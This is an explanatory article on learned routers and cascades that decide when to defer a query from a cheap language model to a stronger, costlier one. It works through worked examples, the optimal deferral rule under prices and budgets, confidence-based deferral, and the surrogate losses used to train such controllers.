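# Learned routers that defer from a cheaper model to a stronger one

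## A cheap model, a strong model and a controller between them

In a deferral system, a cheap AI model answers some queries and a stronger, more expensive one answers the rest. A controller decides which model's answer to use for each query. Deferring a query means passing it from the cheap model to the strong one, and the deferral rate is the share of queries that the strong model answers.

The models are now mostly large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to text, and the controller is often a much smaller program. It may be a fixed rule, such as "defer every query longer than 500 words", or it may have learned from past queries and the two models' results on them. Many controllers compute a score for the query and compare it with a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the deferral rate without retraining. *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action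 Decisions* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a controller more broadly, as a map from each input to an action, and its actions also include looking up evidence and declining to answer. With one cheap and one strong model, the only actions are using the cheap model and deferring to the strong one.

People want a controller because stronger models cost more. Providers charge by the token (a word or a piece of one), and charge more for output than for input. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from the same company, costs $4 and $20, which is forty times as much per token.

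How much this matters depends on volume. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) considers a small business whose customers ask 360,000 questions a month, each with about 1,800 tokens of prompt and 80 tokens of answer. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 would cost the business roughly $21,200 a month. At Anthropic's current rates, the same traffic would cost about $3,170 on Opus 5.5 and about $79 on Haiku 5.5. A controller that used Haiku and deferred a fifth of the queries to Opus would bring the bill to about $700. Whether that money is well spent depends on whether the controller defers the queries that Opus would answer better. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers would use more output tokens and cost more than these figures.

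### Before the answer or after it

A router is a controller that chooses between the two models before either has answered, using the query and what it has learned about the models. Only the chosen model runs. In a cascade, the cheap model answers first, and the controller then accepts that answer or defers to the strong model. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) make the same distinction in their survey of the field, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*.

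A cascade has better information because it can judge the cheap model's actual answer, or use the probabilities that model assigned to its own words. But every deferred query requires a call to each model, and the user waits for both. A cascade that defers nearly every query is therefore worse than using the strong model alone.

*Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) sorts several well-known methods by when they decide. RouteLLM and HybridLLM, which choose between a small model and a large one, decide before either model generates text, while FrugalGPT decides afterwards. Cascade-Routing decides at both points, and SATER fine-tunes the small model to decline queries it cannot answer, which is useful in either arrangement. The literature also uses the terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. Chen and colleagues, for instance, call the part of FrugalGPT that selects the models in the chain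 an "LLM router", although the system as a whole is a cascade.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is about half a century older than its use with language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input. Refusing more often reduces errors but leaves more inputs unclassified. Chow described the optimum rule for refusing and the relation between the error and refusal rates. Later authors usually express the rule using penalties. If an error has a penalty of 1 and a refusal has a constant penalty of c, the system should classify an input only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. For example, when c is 0.1, the system should be at least 90% confident.

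This setup ignores who handles a refused input and how well they do it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) included this in the problem in *Predict Responsibly* and called the result "learning to defer". Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at those cases, the model should answer despite its uncertainty, whereas Chow's reasoning would have it pass them to the doctor.

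The formal change is small. The older loss adds a constant penalty for each refusal, while the new one adds the decision-maker's loss on that input. Madras and colleagues proved that the older problem is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every input. They also allowed the decision-maker to be a human or a proprietary black-box model, so the definition covered deferral from one model to another from the start.

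Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, had human experts in mind too: radiologists, or the moderators who screen whatever an automatic filter cannot settle. They wrote the problem as a search for two functions, a classifier h and a rejector r, that together minimise

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

Here x is the input, y the right answer and m the expert's answer. The rejector outputs 1 to defer and 0 to keep the input. 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over inputs. Each input therefore incurs either the classifier's loss or the expert's. The expert's loss can include a fee on top of the penalty for a wrong answer. Mozannar and Sontag also proposed a smooth loss for training the classifier and the rejector.

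Deferral between language models is nearly the same problem, with a strong model in place of the expert and a published price in place of the fee. *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) makes this substitution explicitly, for a small general-purpose model on a device and more accurate models elsewhere that specialise in question answering. An important difference is that Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier together with the rejector, so the classifier can concentrate on inputs where the expert is weak. Someone who rents two language models usually cannot retrain either, and so can train only the controller.

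FrugalGPT applied cascades to commercial language models, and *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) credits it as the original cascade of that kind. Viola and Jones had used a cascade for face detection in 2001, but those earlier designs assumed a fixed set of labels, whereas a language model can answer with any text. Chen and colleagues therefore trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to estimate how reliable an answer is from the query and the answer together. The potential savings were large because, at 2023 prices, input text cost 150 times as much on GPT-4 as on GPT-J, a small open model.

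To judge from financial headlines which way the gold price was moving, the method learned a chain of three models. GPT-J answered first, and the system kept its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise J1-L answered, with a threshold of 0.37, and GPT-4 handled the rest. The chain cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. The paper's best-known figure, a saving of 98%, comes from the same headlines but from a cheaper setting that was meant only to match GPT-4's accuracy, and did so. On the two other datasets the savings were 73% and 59%. The models and prices behind these results are long out of date, and Chen and colleagues warned that the training examples have to resemble later queries.

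A chain of mostly cheap models can beat the best model in it because the cheap ones are sometimes right where the expensive one is wrong. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer and GPT-J gave a right one.

### One hundred queries

To illustrate these quantities, suppose both models have answered the same 100 queries and someone has graded every answer.

| | Strong model right | Strong model wrong |
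|---|---|---|
| Cheap model right | 60 | 5 |
| Cheap model wrong | 20 | 15 |

The cheap model scores 65 and the strong one 80, so the average gap is 15 points. This is the net effect of deferring every query, which gains 20 correct answers and loses 5. On the other 75 queries, the choice of model affects only cost, not accuracy. The average gap does not measure the benefit of deferring any single query. That benefit is the per-query gain, the probability that the strong model is right on the query minus the probability that the cheap one is.

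To compare ways of choosing between the models, we need a common unit for errors and calls. Suppose we count an error as 1, a cheap call as 0.01 and a strong call as 0.10, so that avoiding one error is worth ten strong calls. (The strong model here costs ten times as much as the cheap one, a smaller ratio than Anthropic's forty.) The deferral loss of a query is then the cost of the models called, plus 1 if the answer is wrong. Over 100 queries, always using the cheap model gives 35 errors and a total loss of 35 + 1 = 36, or 0.36 per query. Always using the strong model gives 20 errors and a total loss of 20 + 10 = 30, or 0.30 per query. With these values, the strong model is the better choice if one model must handle every query.

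Two hypothetical routers show how much room there is for improvement. One is the oracle router, which *RouterBench* (2024), an early benchmark for routers, defines as the router that always picks the best-performing model, or the cheapest of them if several tie. In the example, it defers only the 20 queries that the strong model alone gets right. It sends the 15 queries that neither model gets right to the cheap model, because the strong model costs more and would also be wrong. It scores 85, five points above the strong model, and its loss is (15 + 20 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.178. No real controller can do this, because it would need the results of both calls before making either.

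The random router defers a fixed share of queries, chosen at random. If it defers 20 of the 100, it will on average gain 4 correct answers from the 20 queries that need the strong model and lose 1 from the 5 that need the cheap one, for a score of 65 + 4 − 1 = 68.

| Rule | Deferral rate | Score | Average cost of calls | Average deferral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheap | 0% | 65 | 0.010 | 0.360 |
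| Random router | 20% | 68 | 0.028 | 0.348 |
| Always strong | 100% | 80 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Oracle router | 20% | 85 | 0.028 | 0.178 |

In all four rows, the model is chosen before any answer exists. A cascade that deferred the same 20 queries as the oracle would also pay for 20 cheap calls whose answers it discards. Its calls would cost 0.030 per query instead of 0.028, and its loss would be 0.180. Looking at the cheap model's answer first adds little to the loss here because the call costs so little.

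### The cost–accuracy curve

The deferral loss depends on the penalty for an error, which people who run these systems often cannot specify. Most comparisons therefore plot accuracy against average cost per query. Always using the cheap model gives the point (0.010, 65), and always using the strong model gives (0.100, 80). A controller with an adjustable threshold traces a curve between these points as its deferral rate rises from 0% to 100%.

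The random router's curve is a straight line. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) defines this router as one that picks one model with probability p and the other otherwise. Its expected cost and accuracy are therefore weighted averages of the two models' values, and changing p moves the router along the line segment between them. In the example, each random deferral adds 0.15 correct answers on average, which equals the average accuracy gap between the models.

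The curve for a perfectly informed controller starts at the same point but rises much faster. Each of the first 20 deferrals adds one correct answer, which brings the total to 85 at a cost of 0.028. If the controller has to keep deferring, the next 75 queries raise the cost without changing the total, so the curve is flat. Only the cheap model gets the last 5 queries right, so deferring them lowers the total to 80, and the curve ends at the always-strong point.

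Learned controllers should fall somewhere between the line and the oracle's curve. A hypothetical controller that defers 20 queries, including 10 that need the strong model and 1 that needs the cheap one, scores 74 at a cost of 0.028. That is six points above the random router at the same cost. Costs should be matched in this comparison because deferring more queries usually raises the score. The hypothetical controller's deferral loss is 0.288, only a little better than sending everything to the strong model. Real controllers often do worse. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) reports a large and persistent gap to the oracle, and Wang and colleagues found that none of six commercial routers beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost.

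## The best possible rule for deferring

For each query, the best rule chooses the option with the smaller expected loss, counting both errors and calls. Let p(x) be the probability that the cheap model answers query x correctly and q(x) the same probability for the strong model. The per-query gain is then g(x) = q(x) − p(x). An error still adds 1 to the loss, and a and b are the costs of a cheap and a strong call (0.01 and 0.10 in the running example).

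If a router keeps a query, the expected loss is 1 − p(x) + a. If it defers, the expected loss is 1 − q(x) + b. The deferral loss of a rule r is the average over all queries:

L(r) = E[ (1 − p(x) + a) · 1{r(x) = 0} + (1 − q(x) + b) · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

Every query is either kept or deferred, so 1{r(x) = 0} equals 1 − 1{r(x) = 1}. Substituting that and collecting terms gives

L(r) = E[ 1 − p(x) + a ] + E[ (b − a − g(x)) · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

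The first part is the loss of always using the cheap model, which no controller can change. The second part adds one term for each deferred query, and the decision on one query has no effect on the term for another. The total is therefore smallest when the router defers exactly those queries whose term is negative:

defer when g(x) > b − a.

In the running example, the router should defer when the strong model's chance of being right is more than nine percentage points higher than the cheap model's. A cascade decides after making the cheap call, so it pays for that call whether or not it defers. Its expected loss from deferring is 1 − q(x) + a + b, but the cheap call's cost a cancels out of the comparison, so the cascade should defer when g(x) > b, which is 0.10 in the example.

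*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves the rule for both cases, using a single constant c for the cost of deferring. Mozannar and Sontag had already derived the rule for a cost of zero. Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that, with more than two models, the best choice is the model with the lowest sum of error probability and cost.

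### What "best possible" means

The probabilities depend on the information available to the controller, and a cascade has more than a router because it also has the cheap model's answer. Suppose the cheap model's answer to a query varies from run to run and is right half the time, while the strong model is right with probability 0.80. Deferring gives a router an expected gain of 0.30, so it defers, for an expected loss of 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A cascade might be able to tell good answers, which are right with probability 0.90, from bad ones, which are right with probability 0.10. It keeps the good ones (loss 0.11) and defers on the bad ones (loss 0.31). If each kind is equally common, its average loss is 0.21, even though it pays for the cheap call every time.

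The best rule is also weaker than the oracle router, which has access to the outcomes and not just their probabilities. Suppose a router can distinguish only three kinds of query among the hundred from the first section.

| Kind of query | Number | Only strong model right | Only cheap model right | Gain per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 30 | 7 | 1 | 0.20 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 4 | −0.06 |

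With a price of 0.09, the best rule defers kinds A and B. It gains 18 correct answers, for a score of 83. Its deferral loss is 0.225, compared with 0.300 for always using the strong model and 0.178 for the oracle router. No rule based only on these three kinds can achieve a lower loss, but a router that could split kind B further would get closer to the oracle.

A wrong decision loses the difference between the gain and the price. Keeping a query of kind B loses 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11, while keeping one with a gain of 0.10 would lose only 0.01. So a controller needs accurate estimates mainly for queries where a wrong decision would lose a lot. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that if a controller estimates the gain and applies the rule to its estimate, its loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most twice the root-mean-square error of the estimates.

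### A budget in place of a price

Many operators cannot say what an error costs them but do know how many strong calls they can afford. Their problem is to maximise accuracy while deferring at most a share B of the queries:

maximise E[ p(x) + g(x) · 1{r(x) = 1} ] subject to E[ 1{r(x) = 1} ] ≤ B.

The standard method introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, a charge on each deferral that stands in for the limit. The quantity to maximise becomes

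E[ p(x) ] + E[ (g(x) − λ) · 1{r(x) = 1} ] + λB.

Only the middle term depends on the rule, and it is largest when the controller defers the queries with g(x) > λ. This is the earlier rule with λ as the threshold. To find λ, one raises it from zero until the deferral rate falls to B. If the budget covers every query with a positive gain, λ stays at zero and part of the budget goes unused, because deferring the remaining queries would lower accuracy.

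The threshold has to be the same for every query. If a controller deferred a query with a gain of 0.10 but kept one with a gain of 0.30, swapping the two decisions would raise accuracy without more calls to the stronger model.

When queries tie on gain, the budget may cover only some of them. With a budget of 35% in the example, the controller can defer all 20 queries of kind A and has 15 deferrals left for the 30 tied queries of kind B. It sets λ at 0.20 and defers each query of kind B with probability one half. The expected score is 65 + 12 + 3 = 80, which matches the strong model's score with about a third of the calls to that model.

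The multiplier also gives the cost per error that the budget implies. At this point, one more deferral would add 0.20 of a correct answer and raise spending on calls by 0.09. An operator who chooses to stop there acts as if an error cost 0.09 / 0.20 = 0.45, less than half the value the running example assumes.

If the budget is in money, the price of each call matters too. In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) write the average cost of a cascade with fixed prices as the cheap model's cost plus the deferral rate times the strong model's. In the example, a budget of 0.045 per query therefore allows a deferral rate of 35%. When long queries cost more than short ones, the controller should compare g(x) with λ times the extra cost of deferring that query, so that the money goes where it buys the most accuracy.

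Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove the general result for routers. The best strategy picks the model with the highest estimated quality minus λ times estimated cost. When models tie, it chooses at random between the cheapest and the most expensive of them. In their example, two models cost 0.9 and 1. The first is better at mathematics (0.8 against 0.5), and the second is better at code (0.8 against 0.5) and general queries (0.9 against 0.8). With λ = 1, the models tie on general queries because the second is better by 0.1 and costs 0.1 more, so the router can send 70% of those queries to the first model and 30% to the second. Earlier work allowed only deterministic rules, which in general cannot use a budget exactly. The theorem takes the quality estimates as given, and Dekoninck and colleagues stress that the strategy fails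 if they are inaccurate.

*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani et al., 2026) extends the result to a cheap model that may answer several times. The controller should find the cheap model's answer that is most likely to be right, subtract its probability of being right from the strong model's, and defer if the difference exceeds a single global threshold.

### When some errors cost more than others

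So far every error has cost 1. In general, let e_cheap(x) and e_strong(x) be the expected cost of the errors that each model would make on the query. The same derivation gives

defer when e_cheap(x) − e_strong(x) > price of deferring.

Jitkrittum and colleagues say their formulation extends easily to unequal costs. The quality measure of Dekoninck and colleagues can be accuracy, user preference or anything else the operator cares about.

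The simplest case is a query on which any error has a loss of w instead of 1. This multiplies the gain from deferring by w, so the rule becomes g(x) > price / w. With a price of 0.09, a router should defer a question about drug doses with w = 10 if the gain g(x) exceeds 0.009. For idle chat with w = 0.05, the threshold would be 1.8, which no gain can reach, so the cheap model should always answer.

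The kind of error can also matter. Suppose two models screen posts, and the penalty is 10 for missing a harmful post and 1 for blocking a harmless one. On 100 posts of some type, the cheap model misses 6 harmful posts and blocks 4 harmless ones, for a total penalty of 64. The strong model misses 1 and blocks 9, for a total of 19. Both are right on 90 of the posts, so deferring doesn't improve accuracy, but it reduces the penalty by 0.45 per post, five times the router's price. Training a router only on whether answers are right would give it no incentive to defer these posts.

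### Confidence as a substitute for the gain

The best rule needs q(x), the strong model's chance of being right, but the controller cannot see the strong model's answer without paying to run that model. The usual shortcut is to ignore q(x) and defer when the cheap model's confidence is low. This is Chow's rule, with deferral to the strong model replacing refusal to answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes confidence computed from token probabilities as the established signal for cascades that generate text, and traces it to Chow's work.

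Chow's rule follows from the best rule if the strong model is always right. Then q(x) = 1, the gain is 1 − p(x), and the condition g(x) > c becomes p(x) < 1 − c. Chow's rule also follows if the strong model makes mistakes but is equally reliable on every query. For example, if it is right with probability 0.80 on every query and c = 0.10, the cascade should defer whenever the cheap model's probability of being right is below 0.70.

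Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. A threshold on the cheap model's true probability of being right is as accurate as the best rule at every deferral rate if ranking queries from least to most confident also ranks them from largest to smallest gain. The strong model may do worse on hard queries, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly than the cheap model's. For example, if q(x) is always halfway between p(x) and 1, the gain is half of 1 − p(x), so the two rankings agree. *UCCI* (2026) also proves when a threshold on the probability of error is cost-optimal, provided the probability is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often errors occur.

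The condition can fail with just two queries. On the first, the cheap model is right with probability 0.30 and the strong one with probability 0.35. On the second, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.95. The gains from deferring are 0.05 and 0.25, so at a price of 0.10 the best cascade rule defers only the second query. A confidence rule that defers the second query must also defer the first, because 0.30 is lower than 0.70.

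| Decision | Loss on first query | Loss on second query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 0.71 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| Defer only the first | 0.76 | 0.31 | 1.07 |
| Defer only the second | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Defer both | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

A confidence threshold between 0.30 and 0.70 produces the worst row in the table, which is worse than never deferring. Tuning the threshold cannot fix this, because no threshold produces the best row. For a router, each deferral costs 0.01 less, but the order of the rows stays the same.

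### Where confidence fails

Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three settings in which the rankings differ and tested each with pairs of image classifiers. They compared confidence rules with small neural networks that took only the first classifier's output probabilities as input. The networks were trained on held-out images to predict either the difference between the two models' results or the second model's confidence. They measured test accuracy at each deferral rate.

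In one setting, the strong model is a specialist. The first classifier was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the second was trained on every dog image and a varying fraction of the rest. When the second model had seen all the other images too, confidence rules were highly competitive. When it had seen only 4% or 2% of them, confidence rules sent it non-dog images, on which it was worse than the first model. The learned rules sent it mostly dog images, and their advantage was clearest at low deferral rates.

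Confidence rules can also defer the wrong inputs when labels are noisy. In a dataset of 100 classes, the researchers gave the training images in 10 or 25 of the classes random labels. Neither model can do better than chance on such images, so deferring them doesn't help, but a confidence rule defers them anyway because the first model's confidence is low. The learned rules did not defer these images and were more accurate than the confidence rule over a wide range of deferral rates. The result also held on a dataset in which 60% of the labels were wrong.

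The last case is a shift between training and use. Both models were trained on data in which some classes had 500 images and others only 50, then tested on equal numbers of images from each class. The larger model was more accurate on the rare classes. A rule trained on which model had been right learned to defer images from those classes, and it did better than deferring based on confidence as the imbalance grew.

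These were small image models, and Jitkrittum and colleagues left language to later work. In language, ambiguous queries are the counterpart to label noise. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) points out that confidence rules often defer such queries, at extra cost, even when the strong model would also do poorly on them.

How much it helps to know which queries the strong model gets right depends on the budget. Suppose a controller can identify exactly which of the hundred queries the cheap model gets wrong, but has no information about the strong model. If it can defer all 35, it recovers the 20 that the strong model gets right and scores 85, the same as the oracle router. It wastes 15 strong calls, which raises a router's loss only from 0.178 to about 0.192. If it can defer only 20 queries, it has to pick them at random from the 35, so it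 recovers about 11 and scores 76, while the oracle router still scores 85.

Noorani and colleagues found the same pattern with language models. They sampled many answers to estimate the true probabilities, which removes any error from training a controller. Even with perfect knowledge of the cheap model's chance of being right, deferring based on that chance did worse than deferring based on an approximation of the gain when the budget allowed deferring at most 40% of queries. At very high budgets, it did slightly better.

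A formula from Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows why a good confidence score can be of little use. It relies on AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Let A_cheap and A_strong be the two models' accuracies. For a two-model cascade, the accuracy that the score adds over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates, is

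A_cheap(1 − A_cheap)(AUROC_cheap − ½) − A_strong(1 − A_strong)(AUROC_strong − ½).

Both AUROCs are for the cheap model's confidence score. The first measures how well the score predicts whether the cheap model is right, and the second how well it predicts whether the strong model is right. In the running example, the cheap model's accuracy is 0.65 and the strong model's is 0.80. If the score has an AUROC of 0.80 for the cheap model and does not predict the strong model's correctness at all, it adds 6.8 points. If it also has an AUROC of 0.75 for the strong model, because both models tend to get the same queries wrong, it adds only 2.8.

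Bouchard tested this with simulated scores in cascades of up to three models. As the score depended more on difficulty that the models share, its AUROC for the first model's own answers stayed at 0.90, but its advantage over random deferral on a set of mathematics problems fell from 3.9 points to −1.1.

### The case for confidence

A confidence rule nevertheless has practical advantages. A language model already computes its token probabilities, so the score requires no extra computation if the provider exposes them. If the budget fixes the deferral rate, the operator can set the threshold from a sample of scores, without grading any answers or calling the strong model. Predicting the gain from deferring usually requires graded answers from both models, and the trained predictor can overfit. In the dog experiment, when the second model had been trained on 8% of the other images, Jitkrittum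 and colleagues found that a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units fitted its training images closely but failed on new ones.

If the controller's inputs do not help predict where the strong model will fail, its best estimate of q(x) is the same for every query, and the learned rule reduces to a confidence rule. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) assumes this by treating the two models' errors as independent, and derives the confidence threshold that meets a target error rate at the lowest cost. For classification, it allows a separate threshold for each class. The best thresholds make the cheap model's excess error over the strong model equal at every class's cut-off, except in classes that are always kept or always deferred. The rule therefore again applies one global threshold to the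 gain, using confidence to find it.

The assumption is surely false for most pairs of language models, but the thresholds worked fairly well. Using the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, Charalampakos and colleagues matched the larger model's 90% accuracy on a sentiment dataset while saving 82% of the computation. On fake news detection, they saved 46% and lost two points of accuracy.

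Bouchard compared the two approaches more directly, choosing the best pair from eight language models for each budget. The table gives the average improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, over the best single model at the same budget. The plain score measures how concentrated the model's token probabilities are, averaged over the answer. The other two scores come from simple regressions trained to predict the difference in correctness between the two models. One regression uses token probabilities, and the other uses embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the prompt and answer.

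| Benchmark | Plain confidence | Gain predicted from token probabilities | Gain predicted from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.93 | 3.89 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 5.72 | 6.62 | 7.20 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 2.80 | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.22 | 7.79 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.01 | 6.48 | 7.32 |

Deferring on plain confidence scores highest on two of the five benchmarks and falls short by at most about 1.5 points on the others. In theory, the best rule uses the gain from deferring, but a simple model's estimate of that gain can be noisy enough to erase the advantage.

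Better estimates can make a larger difference on some tasks. Noorani and colleagues trained one controller to predict whether the cheap model was right, and another to approximate the gain from deferring, using only the two models' ungraded answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the cheap model alone had an accuracy of 38.0%. Deferring 20% of the problems raised accuracy to 46.0% with the first controller and 51.3% with the second. On a set of database queries, with the same share deferred, accuracy was 60.1% with the first and 60.8% with the second.

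## Losses that train the controller

Applying the best rule directly requires p(x) and q(x), the two models' chances of being right, which nobody knows. However, an operator can collect past queries with graded answers from both models. The obvious plan is to take a family of controllers, such as neural networks with a fixed architecture, and pick the one with the lowest deferral loss on those queries.

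Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss gives no such direction, because it is flat except for a jump where the router's decision changes. Suppose a router computes a score z for each query and defers when z is above zero. On a query that only the strong model gets right, the loss in the running example is 1.01 for any negative z and 0.10 for any positive z. Raising z from −2.0 to −1.9 leaves the loss at 1.01, so the slope is zero and gradient descent does not correct the router's mistake.

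For a rule with one parameter, such as a cut-off on query length, one can try every value. For most richer families of rules, exact minimisation is computationally intractable, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong point out in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). The usual remedy is to minimise a surrogate loss, which is smooth and so has a useful slope everywhere. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a rich enough family of controllers, gives the best deferral rule.

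### The softmax surrogate

Mozannar and Sontag proposed the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two classes. Their system trains a classifier and its deferral rule together. An ordinary classifier computes one score per class, g_1(x) to g_K(x). They add one more score, g_⊥(x), for deferring to the expert. The softmax function then turns the K + 1 scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

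s_i(x) = exp(g_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(g_j(x)).

For a training row with input x, right label y and expert answer m, the loss is

−log s_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log s_⊥(x).

The first term falls as the correct label's share rises, as in ordinary classifier training. The second term falls as deferral's share rises, but only on rows where the expert was right. On those rows the two terms compete, because the shares must sum to 1. In use, the system takes the option with the highest score, and defers if that option is ⊥.

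To see why this is consistent, fix an input x and average the loss over what can happen there. Let η_y be the probability that y is the right label and q the probability that the expert is right. The average loss is

−Σ_y η_y · log s_y − q · log s_⊥.

The weights η_y sum to 1, so adding the deferral weight q gives a total of 1 + q. A loss of this form is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight, which gives s_y = η_y / (1 + q) and s_⊥ = q / (1 + q). The shares have the same denominator, so deferral has the highest score exactly when q exceeds the largest η_y. The largest η_y is the best classifier's chance of being right, so this is the best rule when the price of deferring is zero. For example, if three classes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the expert is right with probability 0.8, the shares are about 0.28, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.44, and the system defers.

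Mozannar and Sontag also tested an inconsistent loss, a multiclass version of the earlier one from Madras and colleagues. When trained with it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the system learned never to defer. During training, the classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, so keeping every image came to give the lowest loss.

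### Weighting each row by what is at stake

The formula above counts only errors. Mozannar and Sontag derive it from a more general loss, which accepts any cost for each choice. If c(i) is the cost of choice i on a training row, the general loss is

−Σ_i ( max_j c(j) − c(i) ) · log s_i(x).

Each choice's weight is the largest cost in its row minus its own cost, so the most costly choice gets zero weight. By the same argument as before, the minimiser gives the highest share to the choice with the lowest expected cost.

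With two finished language models there are no classes to learn, and the only choices are to keep the query or defer it. The running example, with 1 for an error, 0.01 for a cheap call and 0.10 for a strong one, gives these weights for a router:

| Result on the row | Rows | Loss if kept | Loss if deferred | Weight on keeping | Weight on deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
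| Only strong right | 20 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Only cheap right | 5 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 0 |

Only one weight in each row is above zero. Softmax with two options is the logistic function, so the general loss reduces to weighted logistic regression, which any statistics package can fit. The label is the better choice for that row, and the weight is how much loss the wrong choice would add. Rows where the models tie have a small weight of 0.09, the extra cost of deferring them. If both calls cost the same, those 75 rows would have zero weight and the router would learn only from the other 25.

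It remains to check that this recovers the best rule. At a given query, let W_defer and W_keep be the average weights. The minimiser's share for deferring is W_defer / (W_defer + W_keep), which is above one half when W_defer is larger. On every row the weight on deferring minus the weight on keeping equals the loss from keeping minus the loss from deferring. Averaging gives

W_defer − W_keep = (1 − p + 0.01) − (1 − q + 0.10) = g(x) − 0.09,

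so the router defers exactly when the gain exceeds the price.

The weights can change the router's decision. Of the 30 queries of kind B from the previous section, the strong model alone gets 7 right and the cheap model alone gets 1. The total weight on deferring is 7 × 0.91 = 6.37, and on keeping it is 1.09 + 22 × 0.09 = 3.07. The share for deferring is 0.67, so the router correctly defers. Without weights, the same labels give 7 votes for deferring and 23 for keeping, so the router would keep all of kind B, and its deferral loss over the hundred queries would be 0.258 instead of 0.225. Unweighted training minimises how often the router picks the worse model, even though most of those mistakes add only 0.09 to a query's loss.

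### One-vs-all losses and calibration

The softmax surrogate yields the right decision, but its scores are awkward to read as probabilities. At the optimum, s_⊥ = q / (1 + q), where q is the expert's chance of being right, so q can be recovered as s_⊥ / (1 − s_⊥). However, training does not keep s_⊥ below one half, and above that point the recovered q is greater than 1.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert on CIFAR-10 who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The recovered probability that the expert was right was above 1 on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. Rounding those values down to 1 left an average calibration error of 7.58 percentage points, because the system was overconfident in the expert.

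Their alternative drops the competition between shares. Each class gets its own yes-or-no question ("is this the right label?"), and so does the expert ("is the expert right?"). With φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), the logistic loss, the training loss for a row is

φ(g_y) + Σ_{k≠y} φ(−g_k) + 1{m = y} · φ(g_⊥) + 1{m ≠ y} · φ(−g_⊥).

The last two terms are an ordinary logistic regression for whether the expert is right, so 1 / (1 + exp(−g_⊥)) estimates q directly and always lies between 0 and 1. The deferral decision works as before, and Verma and Nalisnick prove that this loss is also consistent. If the expert is always right and two classes are equally likely, the softmax optimum is ¼, ¼ and ½, while the one-vs-all optimum is ½, ½ and 1, which needs no conversion. Calibration error in the CIFAR-10 test fell to 3.01 points, and accuracy was comparable or better on tasks including hate speech detection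 and skin lesion classification.

One drawback of one-vs-all training is that the class probabilities no longer have to sum to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that it may work poorly when data are scarce or some classes are rare. The first problem doesn't arise when routing between two already trained language models, because there are no classes. The method then amounts to two separate predictors, one for each model's chance of being right.

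### Training with both models frozen

Operators of language models can usually train only the controller, so joint training is rarely an option. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues, 2023) suits such cases because it splits training into two stages. The first stage trains the predictor with a standard loss. The second holds the predictor fixed and trains only the deferral function, using a new family of consistent surrogate losses. The same split suits any pair of already trained predictors. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) uses it with predictors of which variable causes which.

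In their work on question answering, Montreuil and colleagues prove a bound that shows what is lost by freezing the main model and training only the router. The system's excess loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the router's training improves. The second is the gap between the frozen main model and the best model of its kind, which router training cannot reduce.

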